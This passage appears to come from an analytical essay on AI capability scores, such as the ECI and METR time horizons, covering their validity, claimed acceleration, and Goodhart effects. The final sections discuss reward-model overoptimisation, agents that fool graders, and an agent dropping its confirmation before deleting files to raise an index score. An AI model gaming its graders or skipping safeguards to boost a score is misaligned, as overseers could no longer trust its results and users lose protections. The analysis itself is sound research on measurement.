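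Michell also points out that, oddly, these models derive the distances on the scale from agents' inconsistency. If questions were perfect, so that every agent above a threshold passed and every agent below it failed, the results would show only an order. The distances disappear as questions become sharper. Lewis is not sure this is a defect, because a question with a sharp threshold gives less information than one on which the chance of success rises gradually.

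Early thermometers had a related problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so the scales based on them disagreed slightly. Physicists eventually got a better scale by improving their instruments and their theory together. Lewis accepts that AI researchers might do the same, but they start from a worse position because the ECI and time horizon scales differ in shape far more than the mercury and alcohol scales did.

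### Reading minutes as units of capability

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting this curve to an agent's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the agent's horizon. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. The equation is nearly the same as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures t directly.

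Ho and colleagues linked the two scales. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a line between C and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The line explained 85% of the variance and gives, in minutes,

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula uses their original scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65 rather than 150.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
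| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

o1-mini is just over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the C scale, but only about 15% of the way when measured by horizon in minutes. Every increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, so a straight line on an ECI chart becomes an exponential curve on a chart of minutes. A casual reader would expect very different futures from the two charts, though they largely show the same data.

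Lewis uses two Claude models to show why minutes make a poor unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would have added 426 units, more than the 293 from all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is about eight doublings above one minute.

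He admits that this may be unfair. Estimates of such long horizons are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the upgrade's gain was only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any exponential trend gives the same kind of result. If the horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months always bring a bigger gain in minutes than all the years before them.

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in horizons reflects people more than AI, because human completion times may themselves grow exponentially as tasks get harder. Psychologists do find that such times are spread roughly symmetrically around their average on a logarithmic scale. METR found that its own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the outside experts it timed. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast on every task, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time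 would be the same.

This is consistent with METR's own account, which describes the horizon as a length of task rather than an ability to automate jobs. Because time has a true zero, METR can say that one agent's horizon is twice another's. But it is a mistake to treat the curve as a graph of general capability. Taking logarithms makes that reading more plausible but doesn't fully justify it, because Fithian found that one tenfold step in task length was much easier than the next.

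### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's horizon started growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The ECI's FAQ treats a change in slope as a change in the speed of progress, but the slope also depends on how the scale is spaced. The best score passes each level only once, so nobody can time progress over the same stretch twice. Doubling all distances below the best score as of April 2024 would nearly eliminate the change in slope without altering any model's rank. The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave GPT-4 an interval from 114.60 to 132.66, which is wider than two years of progress at the earlier, slower rate.

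Lewis suggests that a change in the mix of tests might have produced the bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If these benchmarks gave reasoning more weight in the index, those models' scores would rise faster than their general ability. The new benchmarks would also get steep slopes, because they separate the newer models sharply. In the earlier version of the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 on did have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep when Lewis removed the penalty on large values.

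He calls this far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might simply be steeper, in which case the slope parameter would correct for it as intended. Older ones might look shallow because recent models score near 100% on them. He also had to look up some release dates himself, and Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index.

METR's task set similarly combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer programming tasks. Agents' overall scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, roughly the point where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks may separate agents more sharply because they chain many steps together. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% gains four percentage points on a one-step task, but its success rate on a twenty-step task rises from 36% to 82%. Lewis concludes that the ECI and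 the time horizon may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. That seems right for someone who wants to measure the underlying skill, but someone who needs the twenty-step task done would count the whole gain as real.

He also found an anomaly in METR's curve. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. A single curve has to fit both short and long tasks, and removing the short-task failures makes it steeper, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

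Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. These conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

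These checks improve on the original detection method. Ho and colleagues had found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The new checks do less to address Lewis's objection. All three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, and Lewis notes that only one of the main benchmarks in the mathematics index dates from before 2024. Ho and colleagues also refitted their model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks and got similar average rates of progress, but a random subset would usually have the same drift towards reasoning tests.

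The WeirdML results fit both accounts. Lewis treats WeirdML as something like a control because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and shows no bend. Epoch AI points out that it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend could easily have gone unnoticed.

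Lewis's argument is consistent with reasoning models having improved quickly at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically, because checkable answers make those two fields easy to train on. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore fairly good in these fields but weak for capability in general. Testing old and new models on the same tasks from other fields would help settle the wider claim, though the size of any acceleration would still depend on the scale.

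## Whether the score predicts performance outside the tests

People can use a score without knowing what a point on it means. A company that picks the highest-scoring agent it can afford only needs higher-scoring agents to do better at its own work. A score's criterion validity is how well it predicts performance outside the tests. Checking this requires results from outside the tests, which are expensive to collect, so most of the evidence comes from comparing one set of tests with another or from studies that examined AI tools but not a score.

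### What a criterion study needs

In a criterion study, a researcher gives already-scored agents real work and records an outcome, such as the share of customer complaints they resolve. Estimating the correlation between score and outcome precisely requires many agents. If the correlation is 0.7 across ten agents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. With the same correlation across 50 agents, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82.

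A score also predicts performance less well among agents whose scores are close together. Suppose a score correlates at 0.8 with success at work across all agents on the market. If a company considers only the strongest agents, and their scores are half as spread out, the correlation among them falls to about 0.55. A score that reliably separates old agents from new ones can therefore be a poor guide for choosing from a shortlist.

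The outcome that the score is meant to predict should not come from the same kind of test as the score. The researcher should also assign the work at random, because companies tend to give harder jobs to better agents, which hides their advantage. The score also has to predict the outcome better than simpler measures, such as price, release date or a single benchmark. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity.

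In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) applied roughly this design to scores much narrower than a capacity score. They tested 23 openly available models from six families on four well-known commonsense tests and eight other tasks, such as following a character's mistaken belief or recognising sarcasm. They fitted a regression to five families and used it to predict the sixth family's results on the eight tasks, first from model size and three tests unrelated to common sense, then with the commonsense scores added. Adding those scores improved the predictions strongly and consistently on only two of the eight tasks. Revised versions of the commonsense tests, filtered or reworded to fix known flaws, predicted no better than the originals. The eight tasks were also multiple-choice tests, one with only 31 questions, so the study is more useful as an example of the method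 than as evidence about real work.

Even this much checking is unusual. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, presented any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) questions whether more than a few benchmarks have been properly validated. Under the standard in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a score has predictive criterion validity only if it predicts performance in real deployment. Nobody appears to have published a study that meets this standard for the AAI-Index, the AGI score, the ECI or the time horizon.

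### The match between the ECI and the time horizon

The closest substitute for the ECI is the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between their capability scale and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which explained 85% of the variance. When they tried to predict the horizon from single benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%. The median was 62% across the 18 of their 38 benchmarks that had results for at least five of METR's models.

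The gap between 85% and 62% is hard to interpret because the comparisons used different models. Six single benchmarks predicted better than the combined scale, with FrontierMath reaching 97%. But each of the six had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the combined scale had, and with so few models, chance can raise or lower the figure substantially. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real faults in open-source software, did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though METR's tasks are largely software tasks. A fairer comparison would use the same models for every predictor, though the combined scale has the practical advantage that it covers more models.

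Explaining 85% of the variance still leaves sizeable errors. If the models' horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. An agent with a predicted horizon of four hours would have a measured horizon below 1.8 hours or above 9 hours about a third of the time.

Release date weakens this convergent evidence, because two measures that each correlate at 0.95 with the date would share about 81% of their variance even if they had nothing else in common. The match still makes it less likely that either measure is an accident of how its builders processed the data. But both measures come from tests, so an agent could do well on both and still be little use to an employer.

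### Whether several numbers predict better than one

Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out. The data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a fixed set of tests on most leading models, and covered 96 configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) with results on twelve benchmarks. Four of these imitate paid work or work with tools. One is GDPval, a set of professional tasks from many occupations. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven:

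| Predictor | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% | 0.43 |

A plain average of the test scores predicts outside performance far better than date and scale do, and replacing it with a three-number profile cuts the typical error by only about 9%. This gain is probably real for the linear methods that fitted best, since the interval for the improvement excludes zero and the gain appears with two to five factors. With methods based on decision trees, the single number predicted better than the profile.

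The 77% probably makes the average look like a somewhat better predictor than it is, because the eleven predictors always included the other three work-like benchmarks. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have been a harder test. All the outcomes are also benchmark scores, so the study compares two ways of summarising tests without showing how well either predicts performance in real jobs.

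A small average gain can hide larger errors for particular buyers. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues' scale underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single number can't show these differences, which someone who needs a coding agent would want to know about.

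A single score also cannot identify which tasks an agent will fail. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), a method Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, addresses this by rating tasks as well as models. According to the ADeLe Team, the method rates each task's demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention, comprehension and reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. Plotting a model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale gives the model's ability profile. The method predicts the model's result on a new task by comparing the task's demands with this profile.

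Suppose two tasks would each take an expert an hour, but one requires a lot of chemistry knowledge and little reasoning, and the other requires the reverse. A model that reasons well but has little chemistry knowledge will probably pass only the second. A prediction based only on how long an expert takes would be the same for both tasks.

The team tested the method on 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. It reports accuracy as the AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a task the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and only slightly lower, 0.80, on tasks the method hadn't seen. On those unseen tasks, individual models ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

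Whether an AUROC of 0.80 is better than a single score could achieve depends on the baseline. A model's overall score gives the same prediction for every task, so alone it can't do better than 0.5. A stronger baseline would combine that score with one difficulty rating for each task, as METR does with human working time. ADeLe's 18 scales include a time rating of this kind, which the ADeLe Team calls very predictive, though the team says adding the other scales improves prediction substantially. That seems likely, but the 0.80 doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the time rating alone. The 15 models were also answering benchmark questions, so the result may not extend to agents on long projects.

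The team also points out that the models and benchmarks behind the ECI change every few months. If someone did establish a link between the ECI and success at a job, they might have to recheck it after each major update.

### Which work the tests cover

A score that predicts performance in one kind of work may not predict it in another. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities, and its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

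Tasks in computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks, although the field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. People do 88% of management work and 70% of legal work on computers, but management gets only 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people. GDPval has the broadest coverage with only 220 tasks, so a test doesn't need to be very large to cover more kinds of work.

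These figures are shares of tasks, and a capacity score can weight benchmarks quite differently. A score could also still predict how well agents do the work of managers or lawyers, despite thin coverage. If one general ability drives most results, a score from coding tests should predict this, but only outcomes from management and law can show whether it does.

Benchmarks can entirely omit capabilities that matter to regulators. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities and found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A high score on the benchmark questions might still correlate with these capabilities, but nobody could confirm that from the tests.

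### Studies of agents and their users at work

The study that most directly examines agents' own output concerns SWE-bench Verified, which counts a software patch as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 patches by five AI models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

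After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others were badly written. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

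That finding concerns the level of the scores. If every model lost the same share of its patches, the ranking would not change. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, so the order might change somewhat, but five models are too few to estimate a correlation. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

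Studies of people using AI are less directly related to any score. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so someone relying on the benchmark would have expected the tools to save time.

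METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because people who rely heavily on AI avoided the study. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. The real time saving is therefore probably larger than the estimates.

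Scores rose between the two trials, and the benefit of using AI probably did too. But each trial compared AI with no AI, so each measured the benefit at only one score level. By the second trial, developers had also gained practice and agentic tools had become more common, which could explain some of the increase in benefit.

Users' estimates of how much AI helps them are a weak criterion, though they are cheaper to collect than trial results. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's trial found a slowdown in the same period as the first estimate, though with different people and a different outcome. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. Users who have read that a model tops the rankings may also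 rate it highly for that reason, which would make the score seem to predict their ratings.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers and tracked how activity changed after developers adopted AI tools. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% when they had autonomous agents as well. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

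How useful the tools look therefore depends heavily on which outcome a researcher picks. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and matching may not remove every difference between the developers. The study ranks generations of tools rather than individual models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher ECI leads to more releases.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to a criterion study because it varied the model. It randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Users finished about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% reduction in task time, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The yearly gain was smaller,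 about 5%, on tasks that needed outside tools, which the models in the experiment mostly couldn't use.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 translators, in which ten times the compute made people 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The same advance in models can therefore be worth different amounts in different jobs. Merali used release date and compute as predictors, so neither experiment tests a capacity score directly.

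### Whether the score or its use is at fault

People who trust capacity scores can reasonably reply that the weaker of these results may reflect how companies use the agents. An agent may be as capable as its score implies, but the company that bought it may adopt it slowly, keep it away from the files it needs, or leave one overloaded employee to check everything it produces.

The GitHub data fit this reply. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In economists' standard formula, this is the generalised mean that Fourati applied to ability scores, with p = −3. If AI coding A and human work H start at 1 and count equally, then

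output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, raising A by 180% raises it by 24%, and no amount of AI coding could raise it by more than 26%. The equal shares are only illustrative, but the example shows how a much better agent could raise total output only slightly until people also speed up testing, review and release.

Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers gives more direct support. On tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone. Their grades rose by about half a point out of seven for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used. Users of the strongest models made the models' work worse. This is strange because a grade of 5 doubled their pay, so they would have earned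 more by handing in the model's answer unchanged. A researcher who saw only the finished work would have concluded that the differences between models didn't affect quality.

Poor use doesn't fully explain the gap between test scores and results outside the tests. In METR's review of patches, maintainers rejected work that had passed the automated tests, even though no user had influenced the result. Slow adoption can't explain those rejections, though the lack of feedback may account for some of them.

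To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare agents with high and low scores under several conditions:

| Condition | If the score is a poor guide | If people use good agents badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone on real tasks and outsiders grade the results | Similar results | High scorers do better |
| Ordinary users work with the agents | Similar results | Similar results |
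| The company improves training, file access and review | Similar results | High scorers pull ahead |

Most economic data come from the second condition, where both explanations predict the same thing. If adoption is slow, results with the same agent should also improve over the months as its users gain experience, even without a model upgrade. The researchers should decide beforehand how much training and access is enough. Otherwise, a defender of the score could blame any disappointing result on poor use.

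If higher-scoring agents don't produce better results when a buyer's staff work with them in the ordinary way, the cause matters little to the buyer. The score is a poor basis for the purchase, even if it accurately describes what the agents could do alone.

Merali's data already cover the first two conditions for short tasks. Adding a capacity score for each of the 13 models would turn the experiment into a small criterion study, which could test whether the score predicts the results better than simpler predictors such as compute and release date. The estimate would be imprecise, because a correlation of 0.7 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90.

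## How optimising a measure separates it from its target

Suppose a criterion study finds that agents with higher scores do better work, but the developers of those agents had little reason to raise the score. Once a high score brings customers, funding or permission to operate, developers start to choose and change agents to raise it, and the link between score and quality of work may weaken or disappear. This weakening is called a Goodhart effect. It happens when people select or optimise for a proxy, which is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters.

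Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same period, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more they corrupt both the indicator and the process it was supposed to monitor. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Strathern's wording is too strong as a general rule, because a measure can lose some of its value and still be worth using. The size of the loss depends on how optimising the measure breaks its link to the target.

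### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional effects come from error in the score. A developer who trains 100 versions of an agent and releases the highest-scoring one has probably picked a good version whose score was also raised by chance.

Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds for ordinary agents fails at the extremes. The autonomy axis of Chojecki's AAI-Index counts how many actions an agent takes without interruption. Among ordinary agents, long runs may well indicate competence, because weak agents get stuck and ask for help. But the agent with the longest runs may be one that never asks questions, even when its instructions are ambiguous.

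Causal effects occur when someone raises the score by some means other than improving the target. Capable agents might keep longer notes because they find more worth recording. If a developer tells a weak agent to write long notes, a memory score that counts stored facts will go up, but the agent's work may not improve.

Adversarial effects involve people whose aims differ from those of the score's users. The AAI-Index also counts tasks completed per dollar. If a government buys from whichever vendor leads the index, a vendor can cut its prices during the test and raise them afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that when colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, people began to breed them.

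Regressional and extremal effects can arise even if people only choose among existing agents, but causal and adversarial effects require someone to change an agent or its circumstances.

### Picking the best of a hundred

As an example of the regressional case, suppose 100 agents have true capacities drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent's score is its true capacity plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

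The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The expected capacity of an agent with a given score is

expected capacity = score × Var(capacity) / (Var(capacity) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true capacity averages half its score, or 1.77. A buyer who could see true capacity would get an agent at 2.51, and one who chose at random would get 0. Choosing by score therefore gets the buyer about 71% of the possible gain.

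*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this regressional effect as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark the score down. The correction can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. An agent that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected capacity of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected capacity of 2. But when all the scores are equally noisy, the correction leaves the same winner, and the buyer still gets 1.77 instead of 2.51. For this reason, Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the effect entirely.

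Picking the top scorer from a larger pool still tends to yield a more capable agent. The top scorer among 1,000 agents has, on average, a score of 4.58 and a capacity of 2.29. But the correlation between score and capacity falls from 0.71 across all agents to about 0.30 among the highest-scoring 1%. The score is therefore a poor guide to how agents within that group rank in capacity, even though the group has a higher average capacity than the rest.

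### When an error is occasionally huge

These results depend on the shape of the error as well as its size. Suppose instead that scores are exact, except that each agent has a 1% chance of triggering a bug in the grading software that adds 10 points. This error has almost the same variance as before, and the correlation between score and capacity across all agents is again 0.71. The top scorer's average capacity is quite different:

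| Agents to choose from | Normal error | Rare 10-point bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

With ten agents, the bug usually affects none of them, and the buyer benefits from exact scores. With 100, it affects at least one agent 63% of the time. An affected agent then wins, usually one of ordinary capacity, so the buyer does worse than with ten. With 1,000, about ten agents have the same bonus, so the most capable of them wins and the buyer does better again.

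That recovery depends on the bonus having a fixed size. A heavy-tailed error can be arbitrarily large, and the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and capacity is not, an extreme score most likely comes from an agent of ordinary capacity with one very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain from selection can vanish when the error has a heavy tail. As the required score rises, the average capacity of the agents that reach it returns to the average of all agents. The proof requires capacity and error to be independent, and extreme capacity to become rarer than extreme error by a sufficiently large and growing factor. It also uses a slightly stricter definition of a heavy tail. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential curve, as a normal distribution's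 does, and capacity has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the average capacity of the selected agents keeps rising indefinitely.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) add some intermediate cases. When the target can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average target value of the selected candidates first rises and then falls back towards that of the whole population. They call this harmful effect of extra selection a strong Goodhart's law. But if the target follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to the target among the highest-scoring candidates.

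They draw a rough warning from the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The warning doesn't apply generally. In one of their own examples, where the target also has a fairly heavy tail, selection starts to do harm only at about the top one in four million. In another example with the same correlation, the harm starts at about one in 256.

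Whether a score's error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error, and that error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling candidates, so stricter selection soon stops helping. (The average true value of the selected candidates tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because the highest scores come mostly from the upper edge of the middling group.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the lowest-value candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and stricter selection finds ever worse candidates. An agent that is bad at its job but good at fooling graders would be such a candidate.

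A score from 0 to 100 can't contain an unlimited error, so these limits do not strictly apply to the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues or to the AAI-Index. But the grading bug shows that rare errors of limited size can still do similar damage in a pool of 100 agents. A correlation estimated from a small sample would probably not reveal the problem, because the sample might not include any affected agents.

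### How the formula directs effort

Developers also change their agents, and a published composite index tells them how much each change is worth. If x is a component's score, w its weight, W the sum of the weights and C the index, then a small improvement in x raises the index by this much per point:

arithmetic mean: w / W

geometric mean: w·C / (W·x)

With equal weights, a developer who maximises the arithmetic mean buys the cheapest points, while the geometric mean also pays more for points on weak components. In this invented example, three components have equal weights:

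| Component | Score | Cost of one point | Arithmetic gain per $10,000 | Geometric gain per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 80 | $10,000 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Planning | 50 | $20,000 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Memory | 20 | $30,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

With $300,000 to spend, a developer who maximises the arithmetic mean raises tool use to its ceiling of 100, spends the rest on planning, and leaves memory at 20. A developer who maximises the geometric mean spends $250,000 on memory and $50,000 on tool use, which brings tool use to about 85 and memory to about 28 and leaves planning at about 50. The second result is probably closer to what a buyer would want if the work needs all three abilities.

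Under the geometric mean, improving the weakest component first is the best investment only if it is not too expensive. With equal weights, the best component to improve is the one with the lowest product of score and cost per point. If a point of memory cost more than $40,000, the developer would start with tool use under either formula.

Neither mean falls when the agent gets worse at something the index does not measure. Suppose users want the agent to ask before it deletes files, but no component measures this. Removing the question saves a step and adds a point to the tool-use score without lowering any other score. This raises the arithmetic mean by 0.33 and the geometric mean by 0.18, so a developer who maximises either one will remove the question. Adding a component for asking first would help, but the index will usually omit something else.

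In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study the same problem in employment contracts. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the more measurable task draws effort away from the other. Teachers paid by their pupils' test results, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good, objective measure of some of the work. Similarly, a buyer who cares about qualities outside an index may want to give the index less influence on contracts, even if it measures its components accurately.

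*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimises such an incomplete objective without limit. The objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum.

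Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being), but the system's objective covers only revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 19. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first because those two are low, and the total can reach 20, with all four at 5. If the system continues until revenue and engagement peak at about 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0 and the total drops to 14.1. Optimising a proxy can therefore improve the outcome at first and later make it worse than it was at the start.

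How bad the result gets depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total value ends below any given level if a neglected attribute can fall far enough and large changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable.

### Experiments with reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then use as a proxy for human judgment when training a chatbot.

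Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of real people, because checking every stage against people would have cost too much. They treated this model's ratings as the truth and called it the gold model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's rating and recorded the gold model's rating as well.

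They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces highly rated answers more often. To track how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these curves fit the gold rating R:

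best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α represents the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where d is about 2.4. The formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

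Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, as the optimised answers became unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer meant better might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the proxy's rating. The loss was smaller with larger proxies, and more training comparisons also improved gold ratings. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

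*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

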